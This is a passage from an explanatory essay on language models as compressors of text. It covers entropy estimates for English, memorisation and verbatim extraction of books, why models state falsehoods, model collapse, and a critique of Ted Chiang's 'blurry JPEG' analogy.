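| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Since a byte has eight bits, 8.3% is about 0.66 bits per byte. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so this is not a clean held-out result. More surprisingly, the largest model, though trained on text, compressed the images and speech better than PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model's predictions adapt to patterns in the current context. (The paper's abstract gives even lower rates, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which do not match its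 results table.) A model that fits one source closely can still do worse on another than no model at all. The small transformer had fitted Wikipedia well, but it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

The results also depend on the test conditions. The transformers compressed pieces of 2,048 bytes, while gzip and LZMA2 compressed the whole file at once. When Delétang and colleagues gave gzip the same short pieces, its compression rate on text rose from 32.3% to 48.1%. Changing the tokenizer from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens raised the rate of a transformer with 6.4 million parameters from 13.6% to 16.4%. Bits per character let us compare models with different tokenizers, but the figure measures the model and its tokenizer together.

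The figures in the last column are so large because they include the model's parameters, which a receiver needs to decode the file. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save on a one-gigabyte file. If the rates in the table held for larger files, a file would need to exceed about 950 gigabytes before Chinchilla's output and parameters together took up less space than LZMA2's output.

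The sender can also avoid transmitting the parameters if sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of text with it, both train their copies on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network. The receiver then needs only the training program and the code, whose length is the sum of the losses along the way, or the area under the loss curve. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) bases a theory of efficient training on minimizing a version of this area. By this measure, a model that learns fast enough can compress its training text well even if its parameters would fill a larger file than the text does.

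### Which compressors are predictors

Delétang and colleagues also turned a compressor, gzip, into a predictor. They appended each possible next byte to the text, compressed the result, and gave a higher probability to the bytes that lengthened the file least. When gzip and Chinchilla completed half-finished images, gzip's completions were much noisier. This may be partly because gzip is a weaker program, but there is also a problem of principle.

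Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove that predictors are equivalent to one class of compressors, those that preserve order. If texts are in dictionary order, their codes must be in order too. Arithmetic coding has this property, because it lays out the pieces of the interval in a fixed order. Let $H$ be the entropy of the source, measured over whole texts. The theorem has two halves:

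- from a predictor with an expected loss of at most $H+\delta$, one can build an order-preserving compressor with an expected length of at most $H+\delta+2$;
- from an order-preserving compressor with an expected length of at most $H+\delta$, one can build a predictor with an expected loss of at most $H+\delta$.

All the algorithms must be efficient, meaning that their running time is at most polynomial in the length of the text. The two bits are the total for a whole text, so they come to 0.002 bits per token for a thousand-token document.

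The first half is arithmetic coding. For the second, Mazor and colleagues feed random bits to the compressor's decoder. A given code of length $L$ appears with probability $2^{-L}$, so the decoder produces the corresponding text with at least that probability, and the loss on the text is at most $L$ bits. This defines a distribution over whole texts, but a predictor needs the total probability of all texts that begin *the cat*, which are too many to list. If the compressor preserves order, the random strings that produce those texts are next to each other, like dictionary entries that start with the same letters. The predictor can find both ends of this range by repeated halving, and the range's length gives the total probability. Dividing the probability of *the cat sat* by that of *the cat* then gives the probability that *sat* comes next.

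The method that Delétang and colleagues used on gzip does not need the order condition, but it can add an error at every token. Suppose a source produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. A compressor that uses one whole bit for each symbol implies probabilities of ½ and ½. It uses about 0.029 bits per symbol more than the source's entropy, or about 290 extra bits over 10,000 symbols.

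Whether the order condition is necessary depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, so do programs that stretch a short random string $x$ of $n$ bits into a string $g(x)$ of $2n$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Mazor and colleagues consider a source that prints $g(x)$ followed by $x$. A compressor that does not preserve order can store only $x$ and let the receiver recompute $g(x)$, which takes $n$ bits and is optimal. A predictor has to read from left to right and cannot distinguish the first $2n$ bits from coin tosses. For long enough strings, its loss exceeds the compressed length by nearly $n$ bits or more, however good the predictor is.

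The condition is unnecessary if one-way functions do not exist, even in a slightly weaker form. In that case, any efficient compressor of a source that can be simulated efficiently yields a nearly optimal predictor. Much of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

The slogan "language modelling is compression" therefore needs a qualification. Every language model gives a compressor of matching quality, but a good compressor gives a good language model only if it preserves order or if a basic assumption of cryptography is false. Delétang and colleagues argue for a full equivalence by appealing to an ideal predictor based on the shortest program that generates the data, but this equivalence fails when the algorithms must be efficient. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression,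 and Meta-Complexity*, distinguish information measured by the length of the shortest program from Shannon's information, which is based on probabilities. The length of the shortest program is in general impossible to compute, and the theory puts no limit on how long the program may run.

Ordinary prose probably contains few cases like this, though a textbook that prints the product of two large primes before the primes themselves would be one. If the primes came first, a predictor could easily work out the product. So even in principle, the loss measures only the regularity that an efficient predictor can use when reading from left to right.

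### Looking for the floor

Apart from chance variation in the sample, a model's loss on clean held-out text is an upper bound on the entropy floor. To tell how close a model is to the floor, researchers need to know the floor's value, which they have been trying to find since before language models existed.

Shannon's approach was to let a person guess each letter repeatedly until the guess was right, and to record the number of guesses. If $q_i$ is the share of letters found on guess $i$ by an ideal guesser, who always tries the most probable letter first, then the entropy satisfies

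$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\le\;H\;\le\;-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i.$$

In the cat example, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bounds are 0.88 and 1.30 bits. The entropy equals the upper bound if every context has these same three probabilities. It equals the lower bound if the next word is certain in 30% of contexts, equally likely to be either of two words in 40%, and equally likely to be any of three in the remaining 30%. In both cases the guesser is right on the first attempt 60% of the time, on the second 30% and on the third 10%, so guess counts alone cannot distinguish the two sources.

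Shannon took his passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He warned that 100 samples leave a considerable sampling error and that the lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser, though rough calculations convinced him that this bound was safe. He also expected that over longer stretches of text the entropy would be lower still and would depend more on the type of text. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later narrowed the range by having a program play the game. Mahoney knew the entropy under the program's own model, so he could see where it fell between the bounds. In his largest simulation, it was about 62% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. He concluded that English has at most 1.1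 bits per character, which assumes that people's guesses are distributed as his program's were.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets, so that people could express how confident they were. A player divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right symbol pays 27 for 1. If the player puts a fraction $p_t$ on the symbol that comes next, the capital is multiplied by $27p_t$. Starting from one unit, the capital after $n$ symbols is $S_n=27^n\prod_t p_t$, and the entropy estimate is

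$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\log_{27}S_n\right)\log_2 27=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p_t.$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss, with a person in place of the model. In a long enough game, the estimate from a player who knew the true probabilities would approach the entropy, and the estimate from any other player would be an upper bound. Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits per symbol. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Cover and King's upper bound as 1.25. But the players bet on only 75 characters from the same biography.

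Language models can repeat Shannon's guessing game over far more text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss per character of four models, with one to eight billion parameters, as the context grew. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's bounds. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the loss kept falling slowly and showed no sign of a plateau at about 10,000 characters. Poems had higher losses, which seemed to level off.

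This leaves open whether the entropy per character has a positive floor. It is defined as the limit as the context grows, and in an older reading of Shannon's data, the uncertainty falls in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that continued indefinitely, the limit would be zero, and a text four times as long would contain only twice as much information. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower fall at long contexts, but they consider their results compatible with a limit of zero. They also cannot tell whether the difference between web text and poetry comes from the texts themselves or from how much of each the models had trained on.

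For three of the four models, the average loss was close to the average uncertainty in the models' own predictions. This agreement doesn't show that the models are near the floor, because a very poor predictor can have it as well as a perfect one. For example, a model that ignores the context and gives every letter its overall frequency in English has an uncertainty and a loss of 4.03 bits each, far above anybody's estimate of the floor. Scheibner and colleagues also say that a close approximation is not the only explanation for the agreement.

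*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the entropy of text without a language model. It reduces books to lower-case letters and spaces, then calculates the entropy from how often symbols follow recurring sequences of earlier symbols. It gives 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5. Unlike a held-out loss, this kind of estimate can err in either direction, so 0.77 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true entropy. The similar figures also don't imply that the texts are similar, since two sources can be equally predictable and have hardly a sentence in common.

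Scaling laws, the formulas that describe how loss falls as models, data or training grow, seem to offer a shortcut. They often contain a constant that remains when everything else has shrunk to nothing. Gu and colleagues fit the loss of a small transformer after $t$ training steps with

$$\text{loss}=L_0+\left(\frac{B}{t}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \beta=0.12.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss after unlimited training. It is not the entropy of the text, because a network with more than this one's two layers and 1.7 million parameters could presumably reach a lower loss. Letting the model and the data also grow without limit would remove this objection, but the constant would still be an extrapolation. With an exponent of 0.12, halving the part of the loss above $L_0$ takes over 300 times as many steps, so measurements stop long before the curve flattens. For example, one curve could have an exponent of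 0.12 and a constant of 2.0, and another an exponent of 0.14 and a constant of 2.21. With suitable values of $B$, the two stay within about 0.01 of each other while training grows a hundredfold and the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.15. Ordinary noise could hide that gap, even though the difference between the constants is about twenty times as large.

The best upper bounds on the entropy of English are around or somewhat below one bit per character, and no measurement gives a reliable lower bound for a real collection of text. The figures also come from different texts, alphabets and context lengths. Two models' losses on the same text are enough to show which is closer to the entropy, but claiming that a model has nearly reached it requires a guess about how low the entropy is.

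### What an average loss hides

Average loss summarizes a model's general ability well. Huang and colleagues compared 31 models and found a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and average benchmark scores in each of three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They included only well-trained models, and more data and computing power probably improve both loss and benchmark scores. The correlation is a good reason to expect a model with a much lower loss to be more capable overall, but not to expect it to be right about any particular thing.

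A match report of 1,000 tokens might give the losing side's score in a single token. One model has kept track of the match and gives the right number a probability of 0.5, while another gives it 0.01. The difference in loss on that token is 5.6 bits, or 0.0056 bits per token averaged over the report. If the report contains 100 commas, the second model can make up the difference by raising the probability of each comma from 0.50 to 0.52. The two models then have almost the same average loss, although the first is much better at predicting the score.

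Scheibner and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of losses as well as the average. With more context, a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, and this accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. There was also a long tail of tokens with high losses, so the average combined many losses near zero with a smaller number of large ones. Tokens with high losses are not always the important ones, since an unusual name can be hard to predict but trivial. Evaluators who care about scores, negations or dates should therefore measure the loss on those tokens separately.

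They should also separate short contexts from long ones. In a training run that Scheibner and colleagues followed, the loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while the loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. This difference had little effect on the average loss. If the last paragraph of a long match report depends on the winner named in the first, a model that misses the connection can add only a few bits to its total loss.

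## Testing whether the model is a blurred copy of its training text

The best-known claim that a language model is a degraded copy of its training text comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in his *New Yorker* essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He begins with a Xerox photocopier that workers at a German construction company used in 2013 to copy a floor plan. The plan showed three rooms, labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. The machine used lossy compression, which saves space by permanently discarding information. It stored one of several similar patches of the image and printed it in place of the others. Two of the labels were therefore wrong, but they were sharp, so the workers lacked the warning that blurred labels would have given.

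Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet and has a server with room for only 1% of the web's text. A program that stored statistical regularities instead of words might fit. It could answer questions with the gist of what the web said, but never with an exact quotation. He thinks ChatGPT is much like this program, and that its fluent false statements are compression artefacts, like the room labels. It seems to understand its material because it rewords it, as a good student would, whereas a program that quoted web pages would look like a search engine. He also argues that it hasn't learned the principles behind the text, since GPT-3, the model ChatGPT was developed from, got only 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right.

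He also proposes a test. Resaving a JPEG adds artefacts each time, so if the analogy is right, a company should not want to train its next model on text written by the last one. He predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. If models began to write text as good as the text they learned from, he says, the analogy would no longer apply.

### How much text the parameters can hold

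*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which comes to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The strings had no pattern to learn, so the loss on them could fall only if the model stored part of their content. If the loss on one string falls from 704 bits to 200, the model has stored 504 bits of it. The researchers added up the stored bits and enlarged the data set until the total stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings. Their overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision added no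 storage.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes of text per token, that is 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. If a good lossless compressor reduced the text to one bit per character, it would take up 7.5 terabytes, close to the roughly 7 terabytes that Morris and colleagues give. That is still about 2,000 times the model's capacity, while Chiang's imaginary server needed a compression ratio of only 100 to 1.

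The capacity figure is extrapolated from the random-string experiments, in which the largest model had about 20 million parameters. Other methods give lower values. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that each appear 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels in another family of small transformers. At these rates, the 8-billion-parameter model would have a capacity of 2 gigabytes or 0.8 gigabytes. On any of these estimates, the model must lose most of the wording of its training text, and the evidence so far supports Chiang.

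A blurred copy still resembles its original more than anything else, so if a model were a blurred copy of its training text, it should do better on passages from that text than on similar passages it has never seen. Morris and colleagues tested this with carefully deduplicated web text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word. Models with very small training sets completed every training passage. As the training set grew, the rate fell until it was almost exactly the same as for passages outside the training set. The remaining successes therefore came from generalisation, as when a model completes a sum it has not seen before.

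They also tried to tell the two kinds of passage apart by guessing that any passage with a loss below some cut-off had been in the training set. This worked well for large models trained on small data sets. They fitted a formula to the results and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the guesses will be no better than chance for models with a hundred or more training tokens per parameter, and the Llama model had 1,875. So this test probably could not detect that an average passage had been in the training set. That is hard to reconcile with the model being even a blurred copy of its training text, but it is what we would expect of a function that approximates the source and has lost most of what was peculiar to the sample.

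The same researchers propose a way to measure memorisation of ordinary text, where loss can fall either because the model has memorised a passage or because it has learned general patterns. They compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text from the same source. If a passage takes 240 bits to encode with the reference model and 180 with the model under test, they count the 60 bits saved as memorised. If the model under test needs more bits than the reference model, they count none. The reference model is used to estimate how well a passage can be predicted from general knowledge of such text, which helps in predicting the answer to a sum but not somebody's telephone number.

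### Books that survive word for word

An average over passages without duplicates can hide extreme cases, and real training text contains many duplicates. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used to train models.

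They took a stretch of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which is high for 50 tokens because it means a total loss of only ten bits. At the 3.7 bits per token typical of English text, the loss would be 185 bits and the probability about one in $10^{56}$. As a check, they applied the method to books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the threshold. In one of these books, the closest passage fell short of it by a factor of about ten trillion.

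The table shows how much of two novels lies within passages that a model would reproduce with a given probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

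For most books, even the largest Llama model's results were closer to the result for *Sandman Slim*, and its extraction rate over random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%. But it had stored nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and of Orwell's *1984*. Starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and using a search for the most probable continuation, it generated the whole *Harry Potter* novel with a similarity of 0.992 to the original. Cooper and colleagues had to supply the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

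These results are compatible with the capacity figures because a book is small. At one bit per character, *The Great Gatsby* takes up 34 kilobytes, and 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than 100,000 books of that length. A model has room for any particular book but not for all of its training text, so what it stores depends on which passages training favours.

Duplication is one of the reasons. Suppose storing a passage would save 185 bits each time it occurs. If it occurs once in the corpus, the same parameters would probably reduce the loss more by capturing a pattern common to millions of passages. If it occurs 1,000 times, the same storage saves 185,000 bits. Each copy also produces another update to the parameters in the same direction before training on other text undoes the last one. For example, one of the checks in the book study found that Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole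 copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which must have appeared elsewhere in Phi 4's training data.

Models also memorise less of a passage when they train on more other text. *Hubble* (2025) showed this by inserting chosen passages into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and training models of two sizes on each, along with matching models that had no insertions. Larger models usually store more, but in the table the small Pythia model stored slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than the largest Llama did. Training choices also make a difference, even between models of similar size. Given 50-token openings, Llama 3.1 could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter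 model could reproduce 3.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 5.8%. Researchers still don't fully understand why models retain particular passages.

The test can also miss stored text, so a low figure is only a lower bound on how much the model has stored. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share that Llama 3.1 could reproduce rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt was 800 tokens long instead of 50. In copyright cases, authors have described models as copying machines, and companies have described them as holding only statistical correlations. Each description fits some books and some models. Chiang's description also fits only some cases. He says that nobody looking for an exact quotation would find one, which is false for *Harry Potter*.

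### Where false statements come from

On Chiang's account, a model makes false statements because compression has destroyed something in the original. Some errors probably do arise this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters, so smaller models must lose many facts in their training text. A transformer's shared parameters may also cause errors like the copier's. If two footballers have similar names and careers, their context vectors may be so close that the model gives both the same birthday.

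But a model would make false statements even if it forgot nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors by pointing out that some facts follow no pattern, so knowing a million birthdays does not help with the next one.

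Suppose a corpus contains ten million answered questions about people's birthdays, and two million of them concern people who come up only once. Under a method due to Alan Turing, this 20% share also estimates the chance that the next question from the same source will concern someone who has not come up at all. If one-off names are still common after ten million questions, new names should keep appearing. People in the source answer questions about these new names too, so a model that matches the source must also answer them. Since it has no information about these birthdays, it will nearly always get them wrong, and its overall error rate will be about 20%.

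Kalai and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples that concern a fact seen only once, $m$ the number of wrong answers to each question, $N$ the number of training examples, and $\delta$ the model's miscalibration. For the birthdays, $s$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 364, so the second term is 0.005. With $N$ at ten million the third term is 0.042, and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 15% of the time. A billion examples would raise the guaranteed rate to 19%, while with ten thousand the third term is 0.90 and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also close to the best possible, because they describe an efficient, calibrated method whose error rate for ten million examples would be at most 20.4%.

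The term $\delta$ accounts for models that avoid errors by predicting text badly. A model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that only repeats error-free training documents. $\delta$ is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text receive a probability from the model above a chosen threshold. Training with the cross-entropy loss tends to make this difference small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so a base model makes these errors because it fits the source well.

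The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be stated in only one way, and the proof covers only facts without a pattern. An earlier version appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the general form of that earlier bound no longer constrains anything once the corpus is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it, unless one adds an assumption about how the probabilities are spread.

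Making a model larger while keeping its training text the same should remove compression artefacts, but it cannot supply a birthday that no document mentioned. Both problems can affect a fact that the text mentions only once, because the models in *Physics of Language Models* needed many exposures to each fact to reach their full capacity. When a model makes a false statement, a useful first step is therefore to search the training text, if it is available, for the correct fact.

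A post-trained chatbot could abstain instead of guessing, whatever the bound and the compression ratio. Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for the fact that many don't. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so if a model is 60% confident in an answer, giving it has an expected score of 0.6 and abstaining scores zero. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 75% confident, and deducting three points for each error. The same guess would then have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining would be better. The training text can encourage abstention too. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes an artificial corpus in which 20% of the questions on its main task call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident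 answers learns always to answer.

### Paraphrase and arithmetic

Chiang's warning about paraphrase is fair. A fluent rewording of an encyclopedia article is weak evidence of understanding, because it doesn't show how much the writer could do with the ideas. Correct answers that the training text doesn't contain in any wording would be better evidence, and his own example, arithmetic, is a good place to look for them. He points out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3 had evidently not learned those rules, since its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the one.

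The leading systems of 2026 no longer fail in this way. They handle long sums and work on research-level mathematics. Memorised answers cannot explain even the sums. There are about four billion pairs of five-digit numbers, ignoring order, and each answer contains about 17 bits, so a table of the answers would need some 70 billion bits, more than twice the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. If a model of that size adds any two five-digit numbers correctly without a calculator, it must be using regularities of addition. By Chiang's own standard, it has found at least some of the principles.

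*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* explains why arithmetic differs from birthdays. There is no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, because a rule learned from some cases gives the answers to the rest. But a model may not have time to apply the rule. To add 49,999 and 50,001, it has to write the first digit first, but that digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column. If the second number were 50,000, the answer would begin with a 9 instead of a 1. A model that answers immediately must work out every carry in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes out the addition column by column from right to left, each step needs only two digits and a carry.

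Counting letters shows the same effect. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as tokens such as *D*, *EEP*, *SEE* and *K*, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training text, as the researchers assume, the improvement came from later training that rewarded correct answers and from the extra steps this training taught the model to take.

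Training beyond text prediction therefore seems to explain a good part of the progress since GPT-3, though this comparison doesn't show how much. Text prediction can also teach a model to write out steps if the text contains them. *It's All Training* used neither rewards nor a separate post-training stage, but many of its training documents included written reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the training text of a 600-million-parameter model lowered its average accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Both the effect and the model are small, so this is at most a hint about large systems. Most web pages leave out the intermediate steps, which may be why a model fitted to them had so much trouble with carrying.

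### Training a model on another model's output

A year after Chiang's essay, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested his comparison with repeated photocopying. The paper uses the name model collapse for the gradual loss of information when each model learns from text generated by the one before. In the cat example, the source continues *the cat sat on the* with *mat*, *sofa* and *moon* in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a model matches these exactly and generates ten sentences, there is a 35% chance that none of them ends in *moon*. A second model that matches those ten sentences would then give *moon* a probability of zero, and no later model could recover it. Rare words tend to disappear first, but eventually only one word will be left. It will be *mat* with a probability of 60%, *sofa* with 30% and *moon* with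 10%.

In their main language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole data set, fine-tuned the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28, or by about half a bit per token. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text by searching for probable continuations instead of drawing at random, which probably made the decline worse because the search avoids rare words.

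Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web is added to old text rather than replacing it. They trained sequences of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When the stories generated by each model replaced the earlier training stories, the loss on test stories rose. When they were added to all the earlier stories, the loss stayed the same or fell. The size of the data set does not explain the difference, because the loss still rose, though more slowly, when the replacement sets were as large as the accumulated ones. Collapse was faster when sampling favoured probable words.

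They also prove a result for a simpler case where each model is a linear equation fitted to noisy points generated by the last one. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 units. If all the data are kept, the new points in generation $i$ are only $1/i$ of the total, so they can move the fitted equation only $1/i$ as far and add $1/i^2$ units of squared error. The total error, $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$, never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64 units, however many generations follow.

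Some error remains even when it is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on a growing pile of synthetic data can still end up worse than a model trained on the real data alone. In the image experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error kept rising slowly even when they kept all the earlier data. The "real" children's stories had themselves been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another remedy is to add fresh human text in every round, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites studies in which this works.

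Developers now routinely train models on synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the American company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it while preparing a 20-trillion-token mixture for a large open model. About 6.5 trillion tokens came from rephrasing web pages, another trillion were multilingual, and 800 billion were code. *It's All Training* lists recent models from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the many that also use rephrased text.

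Models wrote the entire corpus in *It's All Training*, turning 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other documents into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this corpus was 16 to 17 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice questions than two identical models trained on Wikipedia itself and on educational documents. On open-ended questions, it led by 11 to 14 points. The other two had some extra training so that they could answer in the required format, but they may still have been at a disadvantage because the synthetic corpus was full of questions and answers and theirs were not. The model trained on synthetic text was weak on tests of broad knowledge from the web, which its few source articles did not cover.

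Companies now train models on text that other models wrote, which meets Chiang's criterion for dropping the analogy, but he had a different situation in mind. A program that rephrases a page works from the original, so its output can be easier to learn from without containing any new facts. Developers go back to the original each time instead of copying the last copy. *It's All Training* cites a finding that rephrasing programs with more than about 3 billion parameters bring diminishing returns, which is some evidence that these programs add form more than knowledge. The experiments suggest that if developers threw away the originals and trained only on unchecked output, they would get much the result Chiang expected.

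### Concentrate, simulation and the photocopier

A week after the essay appeared, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compared training to making orange juice concentrate. For any topic, many possible Wikipedia articles would be as good as the existing one, and which one got written is partly chance. Training removes this randomness, as a factory removes water from juice, and sampling puts some randomness back. Unlike a JPEG, which is supposed to restore the original picture, a language model only has to produce another article of the same kind.

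The blog connects this to an idea from the theory of shortest programs. Suppose the shortest program that prints a certain match report is 5,000 bits long. It might divide into 1,000 bits that describe the set of all acceptable reports of the match, which are the concentrate, and 4,000 bits that pick out the printed report from the $2^{4000}$ in the set, which are the water. Combining the concentrate with the original 4,000 bits restores the original report, which is how lossless coding with a language model works, while combining it with fresh bits produces a new report.

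This comparison fits the finding that an average training passage is no easier for a model to complete than an unseen one. It also explains false statements better than the JPEG comparison does, although the blog does not use it that way. To a model without information about someone's birthday, the date is as random as the choice between *began* and *started*. Sampling fills in both, but readers will accept either verb and only one date. The comparison works less well for *Harry Potter*, where the model has kept the wording. A reader of the blog defended Chiang by saying that the "original picture" could be the knowledge and grammar in the text, not its exact wording. That reading saves the analogy but makes it hard to test, because almost any model that had learned something imperfectly would count as a blurred copy.

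Other critics of the essay compare the model to a simulator, and ChatGPT's polite assistant to one of the characters it can simulate. The same parameters can continue a legal contract, a quarrel or a chess game, depending on the prompt, whereas a picture looks the same whoever opens the file. The comparison also helps explain why a model may fail a word problem and then solve it when the prompt asks for a mathematics teacher's answer. The simulator comparison fits a base model's training target, which averages over many writers until the context narrows them down. It leaves open how much the simulation contains besides the characters' manner of writing.

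Chiang was right that most of the wording is lost and that the resulting errors are hard to notice, and his photocopier illustrates the second point better than the JPEG in his title. But he was wrong to treat the model as an attempt to restore its training text. When a base model gives a birthday missing from that text, it is closer to a copier that prints a plausible area for a room missing from the plan, and better compression would not make the number right.

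## Testing whether the model has learned the world behind the text

Although a missing birthday can't be inferred from the rest of a text, many other missing facts follow from facts the text contains. A model that has learned how the world works should get those missing facts right, but a low loss does not show whether it will.

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) uses the example of an object that can face in four directions, numbered 0 to 3 around a circle. A left turn lowers the number by one and a right turn raises it by one, with 3 next to 0. This gives eight facts, such as that a left turn from 2 leads to 1. Suppose the training text contains all of them except where a right turn from 1 leads. A learner that has grasped that a right turn undoes a left turn can work out that the answer is 2. A learner that has stored the other seven facts separately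 can only guess, but both learners have the same training loss.

The reason is that the loss weights each context by its frequency. If $f(c)$ is the share of positions in the source where the context is $c$, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_c f(c)\,\big[H(c)+D(c)\big],$$

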